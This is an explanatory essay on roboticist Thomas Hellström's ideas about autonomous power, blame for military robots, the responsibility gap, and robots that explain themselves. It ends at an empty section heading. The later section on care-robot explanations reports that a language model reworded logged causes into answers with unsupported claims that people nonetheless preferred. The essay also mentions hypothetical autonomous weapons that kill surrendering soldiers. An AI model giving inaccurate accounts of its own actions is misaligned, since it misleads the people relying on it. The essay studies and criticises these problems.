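# Thomas Hellström on robot autonomy and moral responsibility

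## Hellström's concept of autonomous power

Thomas Hellström is a roboticist and professor of computing science at Umeå University in Sweden. Most of his research concerns machines that work without a person steering them, such as forest vehicles, harvesting robots and robots that help old people. He has also written about the ethics of these machines, particularly whom or what people will blame when one does harm. Autonomous power, a measure of how much a machine can do and decide by itself, is central to that work. Hellström introduced it in *On the Moral Responsibility of Military Robots*, which the journal *Ethics and Information Technology* published online in September 2012 and in print in 2013.

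Hellström came to robotics from other fields. His doctoral work, finished in 2001, applied machine learning to financial prediction. According to Umeå University's profile of him, he also spent several years self-employed, building Seapacer, a ship-control system that optimises propeller pitch, plans routes and regulates speed and fuel use. At Umeå he leads the Intelligent Robotics group, which worked on unmanned forest vehicles and joined two EU projects, CROPS and SWEEPER, to build robots that harvest sweet peppers. He also coordinated two other EU projects, INTRO and SOCRATES. INTRO, which began in 2010, dealt with robots that operate close to people, and SOCRATES (2016–2020) trained fifteen doctoral students in social robotics for eldercare. The university made him full professor in 2016 (*Thomas Hellström new professor*, 2016). Its page *Socially embodied AI* still lists him as full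 professor and as coordinator of a research area called Embodied Interactive AI. He occasionally takes part in public debate. In 2012, for instance, he wrote a popular article on the ethics of war robots, *What is right and wrong for war robots?*, which also ran in the Swedish magazine *Forskning & Framsteg*.

### Why autonomy was not enough

Hellström wanted to identify the military robots that raise questions of moral responsibility. He found autonomy, the obvious criterion, of little use, partly because nobody agreed on what it meant. At a research meeting in Groningen in 2011, more than a hundred people from many disciplines discussed the word at length without settling on a definition, though a few terms kept coming up: independence, self-ruling, internal agenda, internal goal, and intention.

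Existing definitions were too broad. In one that AI researchers often cite, published in 1997, Stan Franklin and Art Graesser define an autonomous agent as a system that is within an environment and part of it. The system senses the environment and acts on it over time, "in pursuit of its own agenda", and its actions affect what it will sense later. Franklin and Graesser themselves noticed that a thermostat meets all of these conditions. It measures the temperature of its room and switches the heating on or off, which changes the temperature it will measure next. Hellström adds that a landmine would also count as fully autonomous under this definition, because its trigger senses a footstep and the resulting explosion affects anything the mine might sense afterwards.

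Hellström grants that someone could argue that the landmine has no agenda of its own and only carries out its maker's, but he doubts that anyone can explain "own agenda" without relying on equally human notions, such as free will. He leaves the question open, and his account does not depend on the answer, because self-rule is only part of what he needs to describe. A machine may run entirely by itself and yet perceive almost nothing and do only one thing, so a word that covers both a landmine and a robot soldier does not distinguish them.

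### The definition

Hellström defines autonomous power as "the amount and level of actions, interactions and decisions" that an agent can perform on its own. Actions are the ways the agent can affect the world. Interactions are its awareness of its surroundings and its adaptation to them. "Decisions" refers to the algorithm that controls how it acts in different situations. The words "on its own" express the old idea of autonomy, and Hellström deliberately keeps them vague to cover both its dictionary and everyday senses.

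"Amount and level" is the vaguest part of the definition, and Hellström admits that it can mean many things. He explains it only for decisions, where it refers directly to the complexity of the algorithm that turns sensor readings into actions, and indirectly to abilities such as learning from experience.

The landmine is completely autonomous in the ordinary sense, but it scores low on every part of autonomous power. Its only action is to explode. It interacts with the world only through a trigger with two states, pressed or not pressed, and its decision rule is to explode if and only if something has pressed the trigger. At the other end of the scale, Hellström imagines an agent with a large variety of actions, an advanced internal decision process and extensive interaction with its surroundings.

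Autonomous power resembles an earlier engineering measure, the degree of automation. In 1992, Thomas Sheridan described degrees of automation for systems in which people and robots work together. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues split the work of such a system into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. The more of this a robot does without human help, the higher the degree of automation. The scale does not measure how hard the work is. Analysing information may mean comparing two numbers, or it may take experience, learning and a grasp of the whole situation, so two robots with the same degree of automation can need vastly different autonomous power. The thermostat would rank near the top of the scale because it performs all four functions without help, although its work is simple. Hellström notes that Sheridan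 discussed the complexity of tasks at length but did not build it into the scale.

### Lethality against autonomous power

A robot that can do a great deal on its own need not be dangerous, so Hellström pairs autonomous power with lethality, a weapon's or robot's physical ability to kill when used as intended. He suggests thinking of lethality as the expected number of casualties. A Boeing 767 can kill thousands of people, but he does not count it as a highly lethal weapon because killing is not its intended use. He then plots some twenty weapons, robots and film characters on a diagram with lethality on the vertical axis and autonomous power on the horizontal axis.

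Traditional weapons are clustered on the left-hand side. Even a crossbow has a little autonomous power in Hellström's view, because once the archer has fired, it carries the arrow to the target without further help. An ordinary bomb has slightly more, since it explodes in response to something it encounters. The Tomahawk cruise missile is well to the right of these, and high up. It uses inertial navigation and compares radar profiles of the ground with stored maps. Near the target, it compares camera images with stored pictures.

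The most common military robots at the time had little autonomous power. About 12,000 ground robots were operating in Iraq by the end of 2008, most of them unarmed, and soldiers steered them from a distance. One armed exception was SWORDS, made by Foster-Miller, which could carry machine guns, grenade launchers or anti-tank rockets. Hellström rates its lethality as fairly high because of these weapons, but its autonomous power as low because a soldier drove it and fired its weapons by remote control. Global Hawk, an unarmed surveillance aircraft that can navigate by itself, has low lethality. The robot vacuum cleaner also has low lethality, but Hellström rates its autonomous power as high, above that of SWORDS.

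Of the systems that existed in 2012, Phalanx and the Samsung SGR-1 come closest to what worried Hellström. Phalanx, in service since the 1980s, defends ships against missiles with a machine gun on a rotating base and a computerised radar that estimates the speed and direction of approaching objects. In automatic mode it searches for, detects, evaluates, tracks and fires at targets without an operator, and the navies of 24 nations had reportedly installed it. The SGR-1 is a stationary guard robot for the Korean Demilitarized Zone. It finds and identifies targets by day and night with laser range finders, thermal cameras and infrared sensors, and can carry machine guns or a device that emits a tone loud enough to make intruders sick. An operator can control it by hand or set it to fire on its own. The fictional humanoids the Terminator and R2D2 have more autonomous power than either system,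 approaching that of a human being, though Hellström adds that the Terminator is less lethal than Phalanx.

The machines to the right of the dotted line in the diagram can kill, and have enough autonomous power for their own algorithms to make that decision from sensor data. Hellström thinks people may come to hold these robots partly responsible. He notes that other machines can also raise moral concerns. Remote-controlled weapons have problems of their own, and surveillance drones threaten privacy.

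### Would two people draw the same diagram?

Hellström acknowledges that both concepts in his diagram are vague, that he placed the items by an intuitive understanding of the definitions, and that the axes may not be linear. Autonomous power has no unit, and he gives no procedure for measuring it. This hardly matters for marking out a field of discussion. But he also holds that people blame robots more as their autonomous power rises, and that claim requires at least a reliable way to rank robots by it.

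Hellström's definition makes machines hard to rank because it combines several qualities. Read literally, it has six, an amount and a level for each of actions, interactions and decisions. When one machine beats another on all six, careful people will agree on the ranking, as they would in placing the Terminator above the landmine. They may disagree when each machine is ahead on some of the qualities. Suppose, for illustration, that a rater scores the Tomahawk and the SGR-1 from 1 to 3 on actions, interactions and decisions. The Tomahawk missile flies a long way and corrects its course, so it might get 3 for actions, 2 for interactions and, because somebody else chose the target, 1 for decisions. The SGR-1 guard robot stays in place but identifies intruders and may open fire, so it might get 1, 2 and 3. With equal weights, the two tie at 6. Giving slightly more weight to decisions puts the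 SGR-1 higher, while favouring actions puts the Tomahawk higher. Hellström ranks the SGR-1 higher, but his definition doesn't specify the weights.

This is awkward because the dotted line runs through this part of the diagram. Hellström treats the Tomahawk cruise missile as a case where talk of responsibility makes no sense, and Phalanx as a case approaching the point where it might. Yet the missile also kills as a result of algorithms that work on sensor data, and matching camera images to a stored picture is hardly simpler than estimating the speed and direction of an incoming object. The two seem to differ in the kind of decision left to the machine. A person has already chosen the Tomahawk's target, while Phalanx in automatic mode determines whether to fire at all. That is a good reason to draw a line between them, but it concerns who selects the target, which a scale of "amount and level"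 does not capture.

Hellström's low rating of SWORDS raises a different doubt. His definition concerns what an agent is *capable* of doing on its own, and by his own description SWORDS could navigate by satellite without a driver. He seems to have rated it low because soldiers were in fact driving it. Yet he rates the SGR-1 by what it does in its automatic mode, although it also has a manual one. Whether raters go by capability or actual use will change their rating of any machine that has both modes.

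Lethality is not much better defined. If it means the expected number of casualties in intended use, a gun for shooting down missiles should score low, especially because its operators confine automatic fire to a predefined "kill box" that civilians may not enter. But Hellström ranks the gun above the Terminator, presumably because of its firepower.

One could easily test whether people agree about machines' autonomous power by giving twenty people the same short descriptions of machines, asking each person to rank them, and measuring how closely the rankings match. Hellström reports no such test. The rankings would probably agree closely at the two ends and vary a good deal in the middle. His concept explains why a landmine and a robot soldier differ although both act alone, which is what he first needed it to do. For comparing real weapons, though, three separate scores would probably work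 better than one.

### Armed autonomous systems in 2026

Hellström's survey of weapons is dated, and more weapons now fall in the middle of his diagram. According to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report from the Washington research institute CSIS, AI handles navigation, target recognition and target tracking in the war in Ukraine, but the systems typically do not find, select and engage targets entirely on their own. A drone that flies itself the last stretch to a target its pilot has chosen is as hard to place on the diagram as the Tomahawk. Ukrainian ground robots completed more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of 2026, but The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* cautions that "unmanned" does not mean "autonomous".

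The Cipher Brief's *Human vs machine operational realities from Ukraine's frontline* describes a later counterpart to Phalanx, Ukraine's Octopus interceptor. It is designed to destroy incoming drones without a person approving each interception, because waiting for approval during a mass attack could lead to deaths. It is less certain whether machines have selected human targets on their own. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) cites a *New Scientist* report that a Ukrainian manufacturer sent ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut about two years earlier, with instructions to destroy whatever they met, and that they killed two Russian soldiers. The test was a one-off, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. Small Wars Journal (2026) reported in August that Ukraine's official position is that it fields no system able to select and engage targets without human involvement.

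International rules have not kept pace with AI weapons. Talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but no commitment to binding rules, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, and Russia blocked formal negotiations all week. The United States, Britain, Israel, Turkey, Japan and South Korea also resisted binding rules, according to two EU diplomats cited in Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross had asked for such rules within a year. Its legal adviser Georgia Hinds told NPR, in *Killer robots* (2026), that under the existing laws of war the commander remains accountable for the use of force and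 a machine cannot be held accountable.

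## Moral responsibility as something people assign to robots

Hellström's main claim about military robots is that people will blame them more as their autonomous power grows. He treats moral responsibility as a quality that observers assign to an agent, in varying degrees, under norms they may never have spelled out. He does not try to settle whether a machine can really be responsible.

Hellström takes this view from several philosophers. Peter Strawson and Daniel Dennett saw responsibility as a practice that a group keeps up because praise encourages actions the group considers good and blame discourages those it considers bad. Peter Asaro, who writes on robot ethics, described a continuum from no responsibility to full responsibility, and pointed out that adults hold children only partly responsible for what they do. People also extend the practice beyond human beings when they sue companies,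 punish them or accuse them of immoral behaviour.

Hellström then turns to a classical account in which responsibility has two parts, causal responsibility and intention. He matches these with the two parts of autonomous power: a robot's ability to affect the world corresponds to causal responsibility, and the extent to which its actions come from its own decision process corresponds to intention. He concludes that the tendency to assign responsibility to a robot "increases with its degree of autonomous power". In his 2010 slides he had equated the two, but in the article he makes the more cautious claim that one increases with the other.

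Some scholars, including Deborah Johnson, hold that machines will always lack intention and so can never be morally responsible. This does not refute Hellström's proposition, because people may well blame something that has no intentions. He says that he takes the observer's point of view when he equates a decision process with intention. The weak point in his argument is the step from the classical account of when someone deserves blame to a conclusion about when people will in fact assign it. That step works only if ordinary people roughly follow the philosophers' criteria, which takes experiments to find out.

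### The early experiments

Hellström relied mainly on two experiments. In the older one, *It's the Computer's Fault*, Friedman and Millett (1995) interviewed 29 male computer science students about two imagined accidents. In one, a computer gave a cancer patient too much radiation, and in the other, a computer that rated job seekers rejected a qualified worker. Hellström correctly reports that 21% of the participants, about six students, held the computer morally responsible, but he leaves out a result that does not help his case. Friedman and Millett varied whether the system was fully automated, had a low-ranking operator such as a hospital orderly, or was overseen by an expert, and they found no significant difference in how the students blamed the computer. So few students blamed it that the test could easily have missed a real effect, but the result does not support a link between autonomy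 and blame.

When the students blamed the computer, 96% of their justifications referred to its part in the events that led to the harm. When they blamed people, 80% referred to a failure to meet a reasonable standard, such as negligence. The students seem to have assigned the computer causal responsibility but not fault.

Kim and Hinds (2006), in *Who Should I Blame?*, tested autonomy more directly, using a robot with a delivery task. According to Hellström, the less autonomous version asked a person for confirmation at one stage, while the more autonomous one decided for itself whether to continue. People gave the more autonomous robot more credit and more blame, and gave less to themselves and to other participants. Hellström writes that the blame was "in proportion to" the robot's autonomy, but the study compared only two levels of autonomy, which is too few to show proportionality. He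 also writes that people blame a robot less if it explains its behaviour, whereas Kim and Hinds reported that explanations reduced the blame people put on other participants "but not the robot".

Kim and Hinds varied autonomy rather than autonomous power, so their experiment cannot test Hellström's stated belief that autonomous power matters more. A proper test would keep independence fixed and vary ability. It might compare two unsupervised delivery robots, one that can only follow a corridor and one that can also open doors, choose routes and ask for directions.

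Another experiment from that period suggests that Hellström's proposition should refer to *perceived* autonomous power. A humanoid robot called Robovie judged a scavenger hunt, miscounted the items, and denied the participants a $20 prize. In interviews, 65% of them said that Robovie was at least partly to blame, according to the University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012). According to The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, 71% believed that Robovie was operating entirely on its own, although the experimenters were controlling it from out of sight. Robovie had very little autonomous power but still drew a good deal of blame, presumably because it appeared to have more. The change fits Hellström's view that observers assign responsibility, but it also means that a manufacturer could change how much people blame a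 robot without changing what it can do.

### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, came closer to testing whether blame keeps rising. Participants read one of three versions of a scenario in which an AI system hacked bank accounts, then rated how much they blamed the AI and its user on separate scales from 0 to 100. Just over fifty people read each version.

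| Who decided what | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| The user ordered the hacking | 47 | 87 |
| The user asked for money, and the AI chose hacking | 74 | 50 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 73 | 49 |

In Carro and Lagnado's experiment, blame for the AI rises steeply and then levels off, even though the AI decides more in the last version than in the one before. Perhaps people look for whoever chose the wrongful act, and once the AI has chosen it, more independence does not increase its blame. Carro and Lagnado did not test Hellström's extension, because they deliberately left the AI's other abilities unchanged.

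Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instruction and a person did the hacking. When ordered to hack, the person scored 87, while the AI had scored 47. When the hacker had chosen to hack, the person scored 94 and the AI 74. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found no such gap in three studies with 628 participants. Some of the studies involved military decisions. People blamed whichever agent had broken a norm, whether human or machine. The results may differ partly because both agents acted independently in these studies, while in Carro and Lagnado's stories one acted on the other's instruction.

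People assign more responsibility to humans when they see the machine working with them as less autonomous. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments about two-member teams that made mistakes with bank loans, with about 1,800 participants in total. Participants gave a human team member 7 to 14 points more responsibility, out of 100, when the other member was an AI than when it was a person. This happened even when they had to imagine being that team member themselves. Nyilasy and colleagues traced the effect to the AI's lower perceived autonomy and found that beliefs about its mind did not explain it.

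Together, these experiments support a modest version of Hellström's claim. People generally blame machines more when the machines seem to decide for themselves than when they seem to follow orders. But no experiment shows blame rising steadily with autonomy, and none separately tests the effect of the range of a machine's abilities, which his concept includes along with autonomy.

### The cruise missile

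The Tomahawk is a difficult case for the proposition. Hellström gives it fairly high autonomous power, yet expects most people to assign it no responsibility. If responsibility rises steadily with autonomous power, people should assign the missile at least a little. A threshold would resolve this, and Hellström implies one when he writes that robots such as Phalanx probably need much more autonomy and power before people regard them as even partly responsible. But he does not say where the threshold lies, and his proposition does not mention one.

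Hellström says the case might be different if the missile communicated with its commander in flight and suggested new target coordinates. This would increase its interactions, as his theory requires, but it would also make the missile more like a person and give it a part in choosing the target. Carro and Lagnado's results suggest that the choice matters most.

Hellström also says that it makes no sense to talk of responsibility for machines to the left of the dotted line in his diagram. The line depends on lethality as well as autonomous power, so it excludes the robot vacuum cleaner, even though he rates its autonomous power highly. Yet participants in the experiments he cites blamed a delivery robot and a program for rating job seekers, neither of which was a weapon. Lethality affects how much a bad decision matters, but it plays no part in his argument about why people assign responsibility.

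### From voters to robots

Hellström finds further support in the military chain of command. Voters give politicians wide freedom to act, and with it a large responsibility. Politicians delegate tasks to commanders within certain limits, and commanders give soldiers strict orders that leave little room for judgement, so both freedom and responsibility decrease down the chain. Remote-controlled robots are at the end and are assigned no responsibility. If soldiers one day give robots orders such as "Secure that hill" and let them decide how to do it, Hellström expects the chain of responsibility to extend to the robots.

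The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* explains that people ascribe responsibility both when they look back to find out who was at fault and when they look ahead to decide who has which duties. A general who assigns responsibility to a captain gives the captain a duty, whereas Hellström's proposition concerns blame after the event. He admits that his approach blurs moral responsibility with tasks, roles and law. The two senses of responsibility often go together in an army, but people cannot sensibly blame a robot just because they gave it a task.

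Hellström insists that sharing responsibility need not release anyone from it. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a superior is responsible for what subordinates do, and following orders does not necessarily excuse the subordinates. Commanders, engineers, politicians and voters might share responsibility with robots in the same way that parents share it with small children.

The principle is sound, but people don't reliably apply it. Carro and Lagnado used separate scales, so participants could have blamed both parties heavily, yet blame for the user fell from 87 to 50 when the AI chose the crime. Meier and colleagues found that the more people blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other. Hellström is therefore right to take seriously the risk that people will use robots as an excuse, even if the excuse is a bad one.

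Not letting people blame the machine can also cause problems, because they may blame the user or the victim instead. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 mock jurors to divide fault for harm involving generative AI, and 36% gave some to the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked the jurors to divide it again. In 27% to 73% of the cases where jurors had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation, they moved some of its share to the user or the victim rather than all of it to the company that had deployed the system.

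### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a responsibility gap. A machine that adapts to its surroundings will do things that its makers and users could not fully predict, and then no person seems responsible for them. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied the problem to war. He imagines an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding them would take too many resources.

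Sparrow considers three candidates for blame. The programmers may have warned the army of the risk, and the machine has since learned from experience, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer accepted a risk, as an artillery officer does, but did not choose the target. The machine cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it. Sparrow argues that a just war requires someone who can be held responsible for each death, so armies should not deploy such weapons.

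Some philosophers deny that the gap exists. Sparrow compares his robots to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control and too immature to be responsible. Using the same comparison, Simpson and Müller reply in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2015) that Joseph Kony and his lieutenants are plainly responsible for killings by the children they armed in the Lord's Resistance Army, because they gave weapons to people who lacked the competence to use them. Johannes Himmelreich argues in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019) that a commander can be responsible for the harm an autonomous weapon does, even though the weapon makes the final decision, because the commander can have enough control over whether that harm occurs. If they are right, the gap is much smaller than Sparrow thinks and mainly covers cases where everyone took proper care and the machine still killed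 the wrong people.

Hellström accepts that Sparrow's conclusion may be reasonable for the robots of 2012, but he argues that in future robots, the learning that makes it harder to blame the makers also makes it more reasonable to blame the robot. If a robot changes its behaviour in response to praise and blame, as reinforcement learning already allows in a basic form, "punishing" it might make sense.

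Sparrow had anticipated something like this. He grants that an army could dock a robot's wages, lock it up or destroy it, but none of this would be punishment unless the robot suffered in a way that mattered morally. If it later turned out to be innocent, people would have to feel that they had seriously wronged it. A robot of that kind would count as a moral person, so sending it to war in place of a soldier would only put one person at risk instead of another.

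The Gradient's essay defends punishment without pain. It describes "machine guilt", an internal state that records a wrong action and its seriousness and causes the robot to revise how it judges such actions in future. This would serve part of the purpose that Strawson and Dennett gave to blame, by discouraging bad behaviour. But machine guilt is hard to distinguish from repair. A dog also learns from scolding, and few people would call it morally responsible for stealing food. Hellström suggests that a robot which learns from blame may meet Aristotle's requirement of deserving it, but an agent does not deserve blame just because blame changes its behaviour. Aristotle also required that the agent know what it is doing. Hellström's argument is fairly convincing if punishment exists only to change behaviour, but it does not help relatives of the dead who want someone to answer for what happened.

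He also replies that society might accept the risk collectively, as it does with traffic. People die on the roads, yet hardly anyone holds the officials who set speed limits responsible, because most people think the benefits of traffic outweigh the deaths. But a driver who runs someone over may still go to prison, and an autonomous weapon has no driver. Road users also mostly benefit from roads, while the civilians whom a foreign robot may kill have neither agreed to the risk nor gained from the robot.

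Simpson and Müller illustrate this objection with the world of *The Wind in the Willows*, where only Toads have cars and Rats, Badgers and Moles always walk. They still think a defence based on tolerable risk can succeed. They argue that war with robots should be compared with war with human soldiers. If robots expose the other side's civilians to less danger than an all-human army would, and engineers have made that danger as small as technically possible, then the civilians gain too. Some deaths would still occur for which nobody was to blame, as when a well-built bridge collapses in a flood that comes once in 300 years.

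Simpson and Müller set a stricter test than Hellström, who asks whether the advantages are large enough for the society that uses the robots. An army could pass Hellström's test by moving danger from its own soldiers to foreign civilians, which Simpson and Müller rule out. Whether any robot would pass their test is an empirical question, and they note that experts disagree. The roboticist Ronald Arkin expects robots to be safer for civilians than soldiers are, while Noel Sharkey expects the opposite.

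### Inclined to blame, or right to?

Hellström warns that being inclined to assign responsibility to robots "does not mean that we are justified in so doing". Later in the same paragraph, he says that advanced learning will make it "more reasonable" to do so. The two statements do not quite contradict each other, because the second depends on a separate premise about learning. But the experiments on blame cannot support that premise. They show how people assign blame, and people can blame a machine for poor reasons or, as with Robovie, because of false beliefs about how it works.

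His theory also makes the warning hard to interpret, because if responsibility is only a quality that observers assign, it is unclear what could make an assignment unjustified. His best answer comes from Strawson and Dennett, who hold that blame is justified when it encourages good conduct and discourages bad. By that standard, blaming a robot that cannot learn from it achieves nothing, and does harm if it lets careless people escape blame. Blaming a robot that can learn might be useful, provided that its makers and commanders remain answerable. This claim is narrower than "more reasonable", and it is consistent with his suggestion that designers should use research on blame to control "unwanted tendencies" to assign responsibility to robots. Friedman and Millett had already proposed that computer systems should make it clear to users that a person is responsible.

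### Moral rules for lethal robots

Hellström thinks that, regardless of who is responsible for a robot's actions, it would be "highly immoral" to build robots that can make life-and-death decisions without giving them some kind of moral framework. He treats moral behaviour as one measure of a robot's performance. A military robot should do its job in an ethically acceptable way, just as a robot vacuum cleaner should remove dust without ruining the furniture.

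Hellström starts from the laws of war. The principle of discrimination allows soldiers to aim only at combatants, and the principle of proportionality requires the expected harm to civilians to be in proportion to the military benefit. In his popular article *What is right and wrong for war robots?*, Hellström argues that a robot should meet a higher standard than a soldier. People sometimes excuse a frightened soldier for shooting before finding out who the target is, but a robot can reasonably be expected to put its own existence at greater risk.

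In 2012 no robot could reliably tell civilians from combatants, so Hellström describes a more limited approach called bounded morality, in which an army uses a robot only where the moral questions are simple. Examples include the "kill box" for Phalanx and the fenced border area that the SGR-1 watches, where nobody is allowed. The moral judgement then lies mostly with the people who draw the boundary, which also makes it easier to say who is responsible when something goes wrong. But the method depends on civilians staying out, and Hellström thinks it will be of limited use for robots that move around freely and meet unforeseen situations. Another safeguard is to require a person to approve each shot, though he notes that the military's long-term aim was for people only to monitor the weapons.

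Hellström ends the popular article with what he calls a free fantasy about a robot that runs amok and commits a war crime. Its memory shows that it had repeatedly witnessed massacres of humans and robots it was supposed to protect. The court treats this as mitigating and, instead of shutting the robot down permanently, sentences it to spend the rest of its life as a cleaner in the basement of the city library. Hellström leaves open whether the sentence is ethical or even meaningful, while Sparrow's answer would depend on whether the robot minded the punishment.

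## Understandable robots and causal reasoning

The court in Hellström's fantasy could look into the robot's memory to find out why it had run amok. People who share a hospital ward or a warehouse with a real robot have to guess its reasons from its behavior, and guessing gets harder as robots gain autonomous power. Much of Hellström's later work deals with this problem. He and Suna Bensch, a colleague in computing science at Umeå, examined what people need to understand about a robot and how the robot could help them understand it. He also studied causal reasoning, which a robot needs in order to explain its actions.

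### What people need to understand

Much research on how people and robots interact tries to make robots recognise what people do, intend and feel. In *Understandable robots*, Hellström and Bensch (2018) instead consider what people need to understand about robots. They argue that this includes a robot's desires, knowledge, beliefs, emotions, perceptions, capabilities and limitations, as well as its intentions. For instance, a nurse who steps behind a moving robot needs to know whether it has noticed her, and a patient who leans on it needs to know whether it can bear his weight.

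Hellström and Bensch call all of this the robot's state of mind. They say one agent understands another to the extent that it knows the other's state of mind well enough to interact with it successfully. Understanding therefore comes in degrees and depends on the purpose. A visitor passing a robot in a corridor only needs to know where it is heading, while a technician needs to know far more. A communicative action is anything an agent does to increase another agent's knowledge of its state of mind. For example, a robot may speak, point, blink a light or project an arrow onto the floor.

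### How the model works

In the model, the robot and the person each have a picture of the other's mind. R is the robot's actual state of mind, and r is the person's picture of it. The size of the difference, |R − r|, measures how badly the person understands the robot. The robot cannot read r directly, so it has to estimate it. If the estimate differs enough from R, the robot performs a communicative action to reduce the mismatch.

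Suppose a care robot is fetching water for a resident when its battery runs low. Its state of mind now includes the low battery, the interrupted errand and a new goal of reaching the charging station. It sees that she is still holding out her hand and infers that she thinks the water is on its way. Because this doesn't match its plan, it selects the facts that would correct her belief and tells her that it has to recharge and will bring the water in half an hour. The robot can infer that she has understood if she lowers her hand, or try again if she keeps waiting.

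*Building a Self-Explanatory Social Robot* (Galeas, Tudela and colleagues, 2025), which Hellström and Bensch co-wrote, describes where a robot could get the facts for such a message. The robot's software modules share a working memory written largely in ordinary concepts. The robot copies important changes in this memory to a causal log, which links each event to the conditions that triggered it. For example, if the robot abandons its task and raises an alarm because it has lost sight of the therapist it was following, the log records that cause.

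Hellström and Bensch give the example of a self-driving car that has decided not to slow down for a pedestrian. How well the car can communicate depends on its theory of mind, the psychologists' term for the ability to attribute mental states to others. Without one, the car assumes that every pedestrian will cross. With a first-order theory, it can infer whether this pedestrian will cross. With a second-order theory, it can also infer whether he believes the car will brake. If he wrongly believes it will, the car honks and flashes its headlights, and he stays on the kerb.

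The example also shows how easily a signal can fail. British drivers often flash their headlights to let someone else go first, so a British pedestrian might take the flash as confirmation that the car will stop. The car could also remove the mismatch by braking. The model concentrates on changing the person's beliefs, but it is often safer for the robot to do what the person expects.

Some robots can work with much less inference. Hellström and Bensch discuss a robotic forklift that projects light patterns onto the floor. A simple version treats the mismatch as always too large, so it projects its planned path all the time. A more advanced version estimates where each person is walking and shows the predicted point of collision only when the paths would meet. The simple version will sometimes show people what they already know, but it cannot misjudge them.

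### Guessing what a person believes

The method depends on the robot's estimate of what the person thinks. If the resident has taken the robot's departure as a refusal, she may hear the remark about the battery as an excuse. *Enhancing robot understandability* describes one way to improve the estimate. In an exploratory study with 36 people, interactions with a robot were more efficient and successful when the person's and the robot's states of mind differed less, even if the robot's instructions were short or vague. The researchers then trained hidden Markov models, which infer a hidden state from a series of visible signs, to estimate the size of this difference from people's behaviour. A robot with such a model could notice that someone is confused, but it would still have to find out what had confused them.

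Vinanzi describes a more ambitious system in *Robot, Did You Read My Mind?* (2025). It tracks an observer's mental states, including false beliefs, during a shared task, and 110 people took part in its evaluation. *The challenges of first-and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction* reports that people interpret a robot's behaviour partly by crediting it with beliefs about beliefs, which robots arguably do not have. People may therefore still expect too much of most robots. For example, someone who thinks a robot already knows that she is confused has little reason to tell it.

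### Two tests of robot explanations

In *Verbal explanations by collaborating robot teams* (2020), Singh, Baranwal and colleagues, including Hellström and Bensch, tested how much a robot should say at a time. Three humanoid Pepper robots passed objects across a table marked with nine cells and announced their moves aloud. One version followed the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim that a speaker should say as much as the listener needs and no more. An algorithm divided the plan into stretches of up to four moves in which either the robot or the object stayed the same, and a robot announced each stretch together. In another version the robots announced every move separately, and in a third they grouped the moves at random.

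Twenty-five people watched videos of all three versions. After the first video, each person wrote down what the robots had done, and the researchers scored the answer from 0 to 1. The averages were 0.61 for the Grice version, 0.58 for single moves and 0.29 for random groups. According to the abstract, the Grice version "leads to the most understanding", but with eight or nine people per version, the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.21). The Grice version also scored only 0.03 higher than the much simpler method of announcing each move.

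The viewers clearly liked the random version best (p = 0.001), although they seemed to remember it worst. Two of them commented that the robots really seemed to interact only in that video. A designer who relied on satisfaction surveys would therefore have picked the version that probably taught people least. The experiment did not test the 2018 model, because the robots did not estimate what their listeners believed.

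*Personalized causal explanations of a robot's behavior* (Galeas, Bensch and colleagues, 2025), which Hellström also co-authored, adapts explanations to the person asking. When someone asks the robot why it did something, it uses machine learning to identify the event and predict whether the speaker is a resident, a relative or a technician. It looks up the event's direct cause in the causal log and turns the entry into a stiff but complete sentence, which a small Llama language model then rewords. In a separate test, the system predicted the right role for 76 of 90 questions.

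Thirty people, most of them staff at the University of Málaga's electronics department, compared four versions of each explanation. The language model had generated these from the cause alone, the cause and the question, the cause and the role, or all three. Participants chose the version based on all three 72% of the time. Few if any of them were residents or relatives of residents. The study measured which explanation they preferred and did not test whether it helped them predict what the robot would do.

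### Convincing but false

The language model can add claims that the causal log doesn't support, although Galeas, Bensch and colleagues say that the log keeps the explanations factually correct and the model only varies the wording. In one of their examples, a relative asks why the robot is moving around her father's room. According to the log, the robot had finished a request by notifying the therapist and was now moving to random places to look for something to do. The reworded answer adds that the robot might remind her father of his medication schedule or help him find something. The logged cause doesn't mention medication, yet 87% of the participants preferred this answer.

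In another answer, a relative is told that the robot offered her father the menu because he "had not eaten yet". The log recorded only that he had not ordered any food, and he might have eaten something a visitor had brought. All thirty participants preferred this version. The error is small, but a daughter might rely on the answer when deciding whether to worry.

In the 2018 model's terms, such an explanation makes the person's picture of the robot less accurate, even though she nods and looks satisfied. The robot would record this as a success, because it can detect her reaction but not whether her new belief is correct. Papagni (2022), in *Challenges and solutions for trustworthy explainable robots*, cites studies suggesting that well-tailored explanations help people trust robots to the right degree. Tailoring can only do this if the content is true. As a safeguard, the robot could check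 the final wording against its log before speaking. This would work for the Málaga robot because its programmers wrote out the conditions for each behaviour in advance. A robot controlled by a large neural network has no such list, so it is harder to establish what a true explanation of its behaviour would be.

### Correlation, intervention and counterfactuals

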